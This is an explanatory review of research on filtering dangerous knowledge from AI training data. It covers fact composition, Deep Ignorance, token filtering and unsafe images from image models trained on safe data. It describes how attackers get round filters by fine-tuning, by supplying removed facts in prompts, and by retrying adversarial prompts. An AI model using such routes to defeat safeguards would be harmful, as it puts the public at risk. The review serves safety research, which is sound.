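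The looped model solves the problem by running the same four layers twice, so whatever it learned about looking up a fact on the first pass is also available on the second. A looped model of the same type was tested on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It scored 79% when only the second fact had never been combined with another in training, and 66% when neither fact had.

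Looped models may need favourable conditions. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a similar invented world with far fewer combinations per fact, and a plain looped model answered almost none of the questions about new bridges. They then built models that pass the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input word. Two of the three versions became nearly perfect when training scored only the final answer. But real language models learn to predict every token, and with that training the best version peaked at 78% on average and then usually got worse.

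A rule against naming poisonous plants would remove "Ostrel seeds can cause heart failure", a combination whose second fact is "drug B leads to heart failure". That would also remove some of the practice that an ordinary model needs to use the dangerous fact as a second step. If the result carries over to large models, a filter therefore protects slightly better than the facts it leaves behind would suggest. However, a permitted sentence such as "Belquin tablets can lead to heart failure" provides the same practice if the invented tablets contain drug B. Medical text contains many such sentences, and a developer would not want to delete them.

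### Larger models without written reasoning

Experiments on small models trained on artificial facts may underestimate what current models can do. Evans calls several 2025 blog posts by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on the earlier research. In one of them, Greenblatt reports that recent models can answer two-hop and three-hop questions without a chain of thought.

Models' ability to join facts falls quickly as the chain gets longer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off on chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They counted a chain only if the model could answer every single-fact question in it. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families got 37% to 64% of questions right when they had to join two facts, and no more than 12% when they had to join four. This decline is steeper than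 it would be if each join were an independent step with a 64% chance of success, in which case a model would complete the three joins in a four-fact chain 26% of the time.

The two-hop scores may even overstate the models' ability to infer unstated facts. The researchers removed chains whose non-adjacent members had a direct link in Wikidata, but a web page could still mention *Jaws* and its director's birth year together.

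The same models answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of three-hop ones, when the facts were in the prompt under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. Kimi was still right 58% of the time at five hops. Smaller models struggle even with the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens and gave them a two-hop puzzle about birth years that was seven short sentences long. The best scored about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained irrelevant text.

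Most open models still seem unable to combine four or more facts without writing out their reasoning. This is not very reassuring, because users can ask a model to reason before it answers.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought turns one hard question into several easy ones, each about a single fact. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering can recall that she was born in 1989, and then that Camilo José Cela won that year. Once the model has written the year, which is the bridge between the two facts, the year is also an ordinary input word, so the mismatch between the bridge as output and the bridge as input disappears.

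This explains why the models of Balesni and colleagues could score at chance without a chain of thought and do well with one, even though their weights were the same. The two-step version of MedSafetyWorld gave its models a similar advantage, since its passages described the bodily changes before the drugs. A developer who switches reasoning off when testing a model trained on a safe-only corpus will therefore underestimate what the model can work out. A company that hosts the model can monitor its written reasoning, but not that of copies people run themselves.

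The direction of the question still matters. A user who asks whether ostrel seeds are dangerous gives the model the start of the chain, so it can write "ostrel seeds contain drug B" and continue from there. If the user instead asks for a plant that causes heart failure, the model has only the end of the chain and must go through candidate plants one by one, unless it has learned those links in reverse from the corpus.

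Models can now sustain much longer reasoning than this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI formulated the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The problem had been open until then, so no training document contained the solution. Developers can no longer assume that a model cannot reach a conclusion just because nobody has written it down.

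### Facts that someone has to measure

Mathematics is the most favourable case, because everything needed to prove a theorem is already in the axioms and earlier results. In the notation used for the ostrel seeds, the theorem belongs to $\mathrm{Cn}(S)$, the set of everything that follows from the sentences in the corpus. The reasoning can be extremely long and difficult, but it never requires a new observation. Lean also rejects wrong steps, so a model can keep trying until it finds a correct one.

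Many dangerous facts can be deduced only if the corpus contains the relevant measurements. Suppose the corpus establishes that quellane and bresk oil give off a gas that makes people faint, and someone wants to know the concentration at which this happens. If one document gives the number of gas molecules per breath that causes fainting and another gives the volume of a breath, the model can calculate the answer. If no document records such measurements, both 1% and 3% may be compatible with everything in the corpus. The answer then lies outside $\mathrm{Cn}(S)$, and the model cannot deduce it however long it reasons.

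By Bayes' rule, the same applies to hints. The distances identified Paris because they would have been different for any other city. But if every document about quellane would have read the same whether the true figure was 1% or 3%, each one multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of them can shift the model towards either figure.

Some facts fall between these extremes, and a model can estimate them. If chemists have measured ten similar gases, the eleventh probably behaves like them, and a good model may guess its properties quite well. Whether the guess is good enough depends on the use. An error of a factor of two hardly matters to someone choosing which of two substances to investigate, but it could ruin a laboratory procedure with narrow tolerances. Without a checker like Lean, the only way to test the guess is to do the experiment. A model can plan that experiment, and a user with a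 laboratory can run it and type in the result, so a missing measurement hinders people without equipment much more than people with it.

Researchers may be able to study the difference using models trained only on old text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes one such model, Talkie, and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. Astronomers knew by then that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so one important piece of evidence was in print. The model might even predict how far the sun bends starlight, but it could not know that the prediction was right, because astronomers did not measure the bending until 1919.

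Such tests need very clean data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the largest historical models were right about up to 0.1% of events after their cutoff date by a strict standard and up to 0.9% by a looser one. It treats these correct answers as leakage from later text. Those rates are low, but a single page about relativity in the training data could make a copied answer look like a discovery. The models were also weak at recalling events from before their cutoff, so a failure to derive relativity would be weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

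A developer who can't remove everything does better to remove measurements than conclusions. A model can still infer a deleted conclusion from other text, though with more work, but it may be unable to work out a measurement once every record of it is gone. Finding every record is hard because safety documents often imply measurements without stating them. For example, if regulators set the workplace limit for a gas at one hundredth of the concentration that makes people faint, anyone who knows the limit and the rule can multiply by 100 to find that concentration.

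## What remains after dangerous knowledge is filtered from real text?

A developer who can't find every record of a dangerous measurement can discard the whole subject, including the useful parts. The strongest evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed the branch of biology most relevant to biological weapons from the training text, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing material.

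### Banning a vocabulary

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed about 6,000 terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, and a simple program searched more than 400 million training documents for them. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus. The rest could go on to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which identified harmless text to keep, such as advice to cover a cough. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

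The researchers used the classifier sparingly. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they dropped every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the total. For the final 50 billion tokens, which gave more weight to specialised text, a "strong" filter did the same, while a "weak" filter used the classifier to restore some documents. Most of the filtering therefore removed documents because of the words they contained, without assessing what each could be used for.

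Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach that total. Everything else was the same, so a large difference in the models' knowledge must be due to the filter.

### Scores before and after

To measure that difference, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,200 questions with four options each. It is a proxy test, so its questions cover harmless biology that overlaps with the knowledge needed to build a weapon. They trained the unfiltered model until it got 50% of the standard questions right. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%, only four points below the model's score.

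They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version. With the options visible, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when the subject comes up.

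Other abilities hardly changed. On tests of common sense, reading comprehension and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, *Deep Ignorance* reports no notable loss with the weak filter and a slight drop on MMLU with the strong one. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because they overlap too much with the subject they had filtered out. A virologist would presumably find a filtered model much less useful, and the published measures of general ability would not show this.

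### Teaching the subject back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. The researchers did this with the same 24,453 papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of training.

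Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not restore their ability to answer dangerous biology questions, although the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. But in MedSafetyWorld, the filtered model gave correct harmful answers 43.20% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The difference makes sense if the MedSafetyWorld model still had the dangerous facts and the biology models did not. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the MedSafetyWorld examples were medical questions and answers, while Wikipedia articles give little practice in what the biology test requires.

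Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes too far, since further training did raise the scores. *Deep Ignorance* claims only that the filtered model resists such training, and predicts that enough good text would teach it the subject.

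The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run it for 100 steps could probably run it for well over 10,000. Getting the text may be harder. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and text with truly dangerous details would presumably be harder still to assemble.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing facts in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models scored almost at chance from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract came with the question.

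The filter removed the facts, but a model still learns how to use such facts from the rest of the text. A model that has never seen the word "quellane" in training can still read a label that warns against mixing it with bresk oil and answer questions about the label.

This test requires little more than reading comprehension, because Claude had instructions to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. A real task might require finding the right papers and knowing which details matter. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web. To their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether large models that know a subject have the same advantage over models that don't. The filtered models scored slightly lower, which is weak evidence that background knowledge helps even when the answer is on the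 page.

*Deep Ignorance* also notes that a person with a good search tool could look up the facts without a model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but a weaker one about a task that involves reading and combining many papers, because the model would do most of that work.

Circuit breaking, applied on top of filtering, kept the models from answering even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on the subject and then supplied the abstract. The ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model, because it could keep the removed documents in a separate library and let the model consult them only when working for trusted users.

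### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping 8% of a corpus to remove one branch of biology discards plenty of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried a finer method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine as a stand-in while keeping biology.

Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels with little enough computation to process the whole corpus. In one version of the filter, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model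 was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens.

Filtering tokens damaged the model's biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. To compare model sizes, Rathi and Radford measured how much training compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text only as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute when placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, and about one thirtieth when the filter removed whole documents. Both fractions shrank as the models got larger.

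A slowdown of 7,000 times is a striking number, but the difference in the models' predictions is much smaller. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as

$$L(C) = kC^{-\alpha}.$$

If the filtered model needs $s$ times as much compute to reach the same loss, then at equal compute its loss is $s^{\alpha}$ times as high. With $\alpha = 0.05$, chosen for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown means one 1.19 times as high.

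The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as it on other subjects. When they answered consumers' health questions in their own words, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. For example, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

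Token filtering was also harder to reverse than document filtering. After token filtering, restoring the largest model's medical ability took about 13 times as much medical text as restoring a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much.

### A narrower filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data without losing related ordinary science. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold.

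Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

of the model's advantage over guessing and left the other two thirds. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in any of the harmless abilities they tested. When they filtered more aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology were the main abilities to suffer.

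They also had trouble judging which classifier to use. A large model prompted to spot violations was best at classifying artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second step in the filter, the trained model's score on the dangerous questions went up slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who tests a classifier only on artificial documents could be badly wrong about how filtering with it will affect a model.

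### Subjects and instructions

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked knowledge of the removed subject, while the filtered model in MedSafetyWorld named correct drugs for almost a third of the harms in its test. The two results are compatible because the filters removed different things.

| Experiment | What the filter removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Most documents that used the subject's vocabulary | Chance-level scores when the options were hidden |
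| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | Chance-level scores on two sets of medical exam questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier judged harmful | Two thirds of the advantage over guessing |
| MedSafetyWorld, narrow filter | Statements going from a harm to its cause | 30.60% correct harmful answers when the tester began the reply |
| MedSafetyWorld, wide filter | Every mention of a harmful outcome | Almost no correct harmful answers |

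A filter that removes a whole subject removes descriptions as well as instructions. If it blocked the terms "quellane" and "bresk oil", it would delete the entire page about household products, including the warning about the gas, and the model would have no fact to turn into instructions. A filter that removes only instructions would leave the warning in place.

MedSafetyWorld's wide filter lowered accuracy on permitted questions, while filtering in *Deep Ignorance* left general ability nearly unchanged. Many of those permitted questions probably asked for deleted facts, whereas the tests of general ability in *Deep Ignorance* mostly avoided the deleted subject, which may explain the difference.

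A developer can accept losing a subject from the training data when few users need it. Cybersecurity is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and warns that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge.

The breadth of the filter is probably not the only reason for the differences in the table. The experiments used models of very different sizes, and Chen and colleagues did not publish the size of theirs or the share of text they removed. Their filter may also have missed some harmful documents. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on the same real corpus, removing only instructions for one and the whole subject for another.

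### Recall or derivation?

None of these experiments on real text tested whether a model can work out a dangerous fact that no training document states. WMDP-Bio mainly measures factual knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* says that the benchmark does not directly measure the ability to cause biological harm. The models also answered without writing out any reasoning, which is when models are worst at combining facts. A chance-level score is therefore good evidence that a model cannot recall the answers, but weaker evidence that it couldn't derive any of them if given time to reason.

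The scores don't even measure recall perfectly. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the final stage of training, expecting it to make the models more ignorant. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False statements can't have taught them the right answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Small changes in proxy test scores may therefore reflect something other than knowledge.

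A better test of derivation would start from facts that survive the filter. An evaluator could choose a harmful conclusion that follows from two permitted documents, check that no remaining document states it, and ask the model for the conclusion while allowing it to reason. The question about ostrel seeds is an example. Removing a whole branch of biology should make such questions much harder, because it usually removes at least one of the two facts.

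Filtering should protect better in some fields than in others. Much of biology rests on observations, which a model can't deduce from unrelated text, whereas a program's weaknesses follow from its code. A model that knows how to program and has the code in its prompt might find a weakness without ever having read about computer security.

Experiments on predicting text give some idea of how much a model can learn about a missing subject from the rest of its training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) removed single topics from a collection of children's stories. A small model trained without any stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. A story about a deadline shares most of its words and grammar with other stories, so predicting text on a removed subject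 is partly a test of general language ability.

Training on permitted science may make a model more capable at harmful tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training open models on harmless chemistry alone made them better at harmful chemistry tasks. The models may already have learned some of the harmful knowledge in pretraining, and the later training may only have made them better at using it. Either way, filtering harmful documents out of the later training data would not have prevented the improvement, because the data contained none.

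Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related limit of their filter. Their classifier detects tokens that contain medical knowledge, as a proxy for tokens that improve medical ability. Some text, such as everyday advice on finding the cause of a problem, could improve that ability without mentioning medicine.

### Larger models

The trends with model size are encouraging so far. Besides their tests on stories, Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language from a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data fell further behind those trained on unfiltered data on the missing subjects, but stayed close on the others.

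The gap grows with model size, whereas one would expect it to shrink if larger models were reconstructing the missing subjects from the rest of the corpus. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from any text. Larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge, which a filtered model has no source for.

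This is evidence against easy reconstruction, but it averages over all the words in a text. A model might predict nuclear physics papers poorly and still derive one particular conclusion from facts it learned elsewhere. The results also depend on finding nearly all the text on a subject. Filtering had very little effect when half the data was unlabelled and stayed in the corpus. The filtered model then predicted the target subjects as well as an unfiltered model given 85% as much training.

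Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They mention GPT-2 as an early case of learning from fragments, because it picked up some French from English web pages that contained occasional French phrases.

The models in these experiments are far behind current ones. Reflection trained Beam on about 43 times as many tokens as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and the unfiltered biology model scored barely higher than it would have by always choosing the longest answer. A model that weak couldn't be expected to derive much from scattered facts, with or without a filter, so its failure is little evidence of what a much stronger model could do if trained on the same filtered corpus.

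Evidence from developers' own models is thin. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found a filter ineffective in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and conclude that results may depend on how a developer builds the filter. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. His forecast goes against the published trends for models with up to 5 billion weights, but those trends don't cover the search tools and long reasoning that make a capable model less dependent on memorised knowledge.

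### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* tested models, including versions of SafeLM, that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models, and a prompt full of examples could also bypass their training.

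*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge but not propensities. A scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of those documents. A propensity such as rudeness needs no special facts. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and it can learn the purpose of insults from novels, news reports and advice on dealing with rude colleagues.

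Rathi and Radford found a similar contrast when they gave their models the same training to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model, trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens, refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They argue that the token-filtered model did better because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxic language is harder, because the words are familiar and only their use is toxic. If this is right, the worry that an ignorant model can't recognise what to refuse applies more to toxic language than to a science missing from its training data.

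The hypothesis is still speculative, because it rests on comparing models of different sizes, built by different groups, with different kinds of text removed. Precision also helps a developer only if the filter finds every form in which the corpus states the fact. The name of a drug that causes a particular harm is precise knowledge, but it survived the narrow filter in MedSafetyWorld because thousands of permitted sentences stated it in some form.

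Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire field gives durable protection but filtering out a niche scientific topic does not, even though facts about a niche topic are as precise as any others. This may be because a model that knows the surrounding science needs very little text to learn one more fact. If so, a developer who removes only the dangerous part of a subject, to keep the useful parts, also keeps most of what an attacker needs to teach the model the part that was removed.

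## Why do image models trained only on safe images still make unsafe ones?

When unsafe pictures are removed from an image model's training data, the remaining pictures still show the people, objects and places that make up unsafe ones. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written prompts, on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. The model trained on no unsafe images still drew pictures that a safety classifier judged unsafe for 16.6% of the test prompts.

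### One model and seven corpora

The system has two main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. The image model starts from random noise and uses those numbers to turn it into a picture step by step. Friedrich and colleagues trained an image model with 1.2 billion weights and kept its ready-made text encoder, T5-Gemma, fixed during training.

Their corpus held 7.94 million images, all made by other image models. A classifier called LlavaGuard checked them against nine categories, including violence, nudity and self-harm, and flagged 96,000 images, or 1.21%. The researchers deleted or repeated the flagged images to make versions with 0%, 5% and 9.6% unsafe content, and they also made smaller corpora. Each trained model generated images for 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard classified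 the results, and three other classifiers did the same as a check.

| Images in the corpus | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe share | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.21% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.21% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
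| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.21% | 23.5% |

On safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. Unsafe training images therefore changed what models drew in response to unsafe prompts but had no visible effect on safe ones. A very small effect could have gone unnoticed, since 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten images.

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Two of the corpora contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model trained on the smaller corpus, where they made up a larger share, did clearly worse. With the share fixed at 1.21%, cutting the corpus from 8 million images to 1 million made no significant difference.

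However, every model trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats. A model whose corpus had an unsafe share $p$ therefore saw about $25.6p$ million unsafe images regardless of corpus size, so exposure always rose with proportion. To separate the two, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images. Doubling its exposure left its rate of unsafe outputs near 18.4%, whereas doubling the proportion at the normal training length added 1.6 percentage points. This was a single run, but it supports their interpretation.

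Unsafe output rose most steeply with the first unsafe images. Raising their share of the training data from 0% to 1.21% added 4 percentage points, and raising it further to 9.6% added only 5.8 more. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described 20.6% unsafe output from 1.2% unsafe input as a 17-fold amplification. That is misleading, because most of this output would have appeared even with no flagged images in the corpus, and nine tenths of the prompts were written to produce it.

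### Attempts to move the floor

Friedrich and colleagues call the rate that remains at 0% the floor, and they tested several possible explanations for it.

| Change to the model trained on 0% unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Keep only images that all four judges pass | 13.6% |
| Train on real web images instead | 23.1% |
| Use a safety-trained text encoder | 9.6% |
| Make the image model three times larger | 16.3% |
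| Train further on safe images | 25.3% |

Requiring all four judges to pass an image removed another 14.7% of the corpus but lowered the floor by only 3 points. Training on 1.5 million real photographs raised the floor, so it isn't specific to synthetic images. Corpus size doesn't explain the rise, since a synthetic corpus of 769,000 images gave 15.3%. Different subject matter might explain it, as might filtering the photographs with LlavaGuard alone.

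For the last row, the researchers trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that the four judges had passed. The rate rose for all seven models. Among the four trained on the largest corpora, it rose most for the one with the cleanest corpus, so the gap between the models with 0% and 9.6% contamination shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

The extra pictures can't have taught the models unsafe content. The researchers suggest that the training made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, and that this raised the measured rate of unsafe images. When they repeated the experiment with a different text encoder, the original 20,000 steps of training produced visual artefacts that the judge flagged as unsafe. After they cut the training to 1,000 steps, the unsafe rate for the model with the original encoder still rose by 8.7 points, so artefacts from overlong training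 probably don't explain the whole increase.

The floor also depends on chance. When the researchers generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts with the 0% model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture and 2% always did. An attacker who tried each prompt 16 times would therefore succeed with about 43% of them, although only about 16% of the pictures were unsafe.

### Unsafe scenes from safe parts

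Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model can compose unsafe pictures from parts it learned in safe ones. For example, a user might ask for office workers pointing and laughing at a colleague in tears. A safe corpus can contain people laughing at a party, a guide pointing at a map, a guest crying at a wedding, and offices. A model that combines these parts as the prompt describes will draw a scene of humiliation.

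*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), which presents a dataset for testing whether classifiers can combine words and pictures, describes an even simpler case, a picture of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses removes the insult, and so does replacing the caption with a plain remark about how skunks smell.

In the account that separates facts from operations, the model learns the parts of a scene from safe images and practises arranging them by training on captions. Producing an unsafe image is easier than answering the question about ostrel seeds, where the model had to infer a harmful conclusion, because the user describes the harmful scene and the model only has to draw it.

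*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested a model for the same ability using a harmless scene, a cow jumping over a candlestick. Only two training captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", and neither described such a scene.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image models from scratch on simple shapes and withheld some combinations. With four shapes and eight colours, models that had seen 75% of the pairings drew all the others correctly. The variety of pairings mattered more than the number of images. In experiments with a fixed number of images, accuracy on new pairings rose from about 40% when each shape had appeared in an average of two colours to 100% when each had appeared in six.

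The models combined some skills unreliably. When asked for a certain number of a certain shape, they usually got the shape wrong, mostly because the objects touched and merged. They also generalised poorly beyond their training range. After training on pictures with two to seven circles, they drew zero, one, eight or nine correctly only about half the time.

Training on 8 million varied pictures gives a model far more practice in combining things than these experiments did, so Friedrich and colleagues' model could plausibly compose unsafe scenes. But Sethi and colleagues also give reason to expect that a model will be much better at rearranging things it has seen than at drawing something unlike anything in its training data.

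### Parts of the system that nobody filtered

Friedrich and colleagues filtered the training images but not the text encoder's training data, which was web-scale data that other developers had already used to train it. In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the unsafe images that the model still produced to this encoder. In the revised version of November 2026, they attributed them to the image model instead.

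One experiment tested whether a single, simple "unsafe" signal in the encoder's output was the cause. The researchers calculated the average difference between the encoder's representations of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, then removed that difference whenever the model generated an image. This didn't help, as the rate of unsafe images went from 15.6% to 16.8%. The result rules out such a signal as the cause, but the encoder could carry the same information in many other ways.

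The encoder could also help the image model combine things it has seen into things it hasn't. If the encoder has learned from text that a bruise is a purple mark on the skin, its representation of "bruise" might lead an image model that has never seen a bruise to draw purple marks on skin. The image model would have learned what purple and skin look like from safe images, but the knowledge of how to combine them would come from the unfiltered text used to train the encoder.

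The safety-trained encoder lowered the floor by changing the request. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, started from CLIP, a widely used model that matches text with images, and trained it on 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe sentences and pictures. If $t^*$ is an unsafe sentence and $c(t^*)$ is the same sentence without its unsafe content, they wanted the new encoder $T$ to satisfy

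$$T(t^*) \approx T_0(c(t^*)),$$

where $T_0$ is the original encoder. A request for colleagues mocking a man in tears would reach the image model as something like a request for people in an office. The lower rate therefore says little about what the image model is able to draw. It also looks better than it should in comparison with T5-Gemma. With ordinary CLIP the floor was 14.7%, so the safety training accounts for about 5 of the 7 points.

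Training also used other outside networks. Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026), a post by the company that developed this image model, describes a version of the training recipe in which the model learns partly by matching the features that ready-made vision networks compute from each training picture. Friedrich and colleagues used networks of this kind. The networks processed only safe pictures during this training, but they had already been trained on other images, so the system as a whole was never trained on safe data alone. They may have passed on distinctions that the model could not have learned from the filtered corpus.

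A study of painting styles had a cleaner design. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on 9.11 million photographs left after filtering out art. They also trained their own image-compression network and used a text encoder trained only on text. A manual check of 10,000 of the remaining images found some form of art in 71, mostly sculptures and logos.

Ren and colleagues then searched for an input that would make the model trained on filtered data produce images in Van Gogh's style, using his paintings as a guide but leaving the model's weights unchanged. The search failed, although the same method worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on plenty of art. But fine-tuning the filtered model on an average of 22 paintings per artist was enough to teach it to imitate those artists' styles.

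### Missed images and mistaken judges

The supposedly clean corpus may also have contained unsafe images. When the other three judges examined it, at least two of them flagged 1.0% of the images, or about 80,000. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this is far too little to explain the floor, but their own main result is that small amounts of contamination have large effects. The curve they fitted to the seven models, with $p$ as a percentage, is

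$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}.$$

At $p = 1.0$, the second term is about 4.7 points, or more than a quarter of the floor. This estimate is rough because the curve treats the corpus as perfectly clean, and the images LlavaGuard missed may be milder than those it caught.

Retraining only on images that all four judges had passed gives better evidence for composition. This removed every suspect image, and the rate was still 13.6%. The judges could share blind spots, but they would have to miss many unsafe images to explain that rate.

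The stricter filter's 3-point improvement could be chance, because the rate for the ordinary 0% corpus ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% across repeated training runs and sets of random noise. That range is itself doubtful, because in the published grid of results, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers for both corpora tested, which looks like a copying error. Leaving them out gives a range of 13.5% to 20.1%, which is still wide.

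Errors by the judges matter more for the floor than for the effect of contamination. All the models face the same judges, so false alarms largely cancel out when comparing them, and all four judges agreed that filtering helped. The floor is an absolute number, and false alarms add to it directly. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

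$$\frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

The judge flagged 18.3% of the 0% model's pictures from adversarial prompts as unsafe. If the judge catches 90% of unsafe pictures, the true rate would be about 19% if it wrongly flags 1% of safe pictures, but only about 10% if it wrongly flags 10% of them. The low rate on safe prompts doesn't show which estimate is closer, because adversarial prompts produce many more borderline pictures.

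The four judges probably make frequent errors. They flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the 0% model's images as unsafe. One of them, LlamaGuard-3, flagged 12.5% of the "0%" training corpus but only 9.2% of the model's output, so by its standard the output had a smaller share of unsafe images than the training data. Another, the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026). *SafetyPairs* (2025) found that general models for interpreting images also struggle to judge safety when two pictures differ only in the detail that makes one unsafe.

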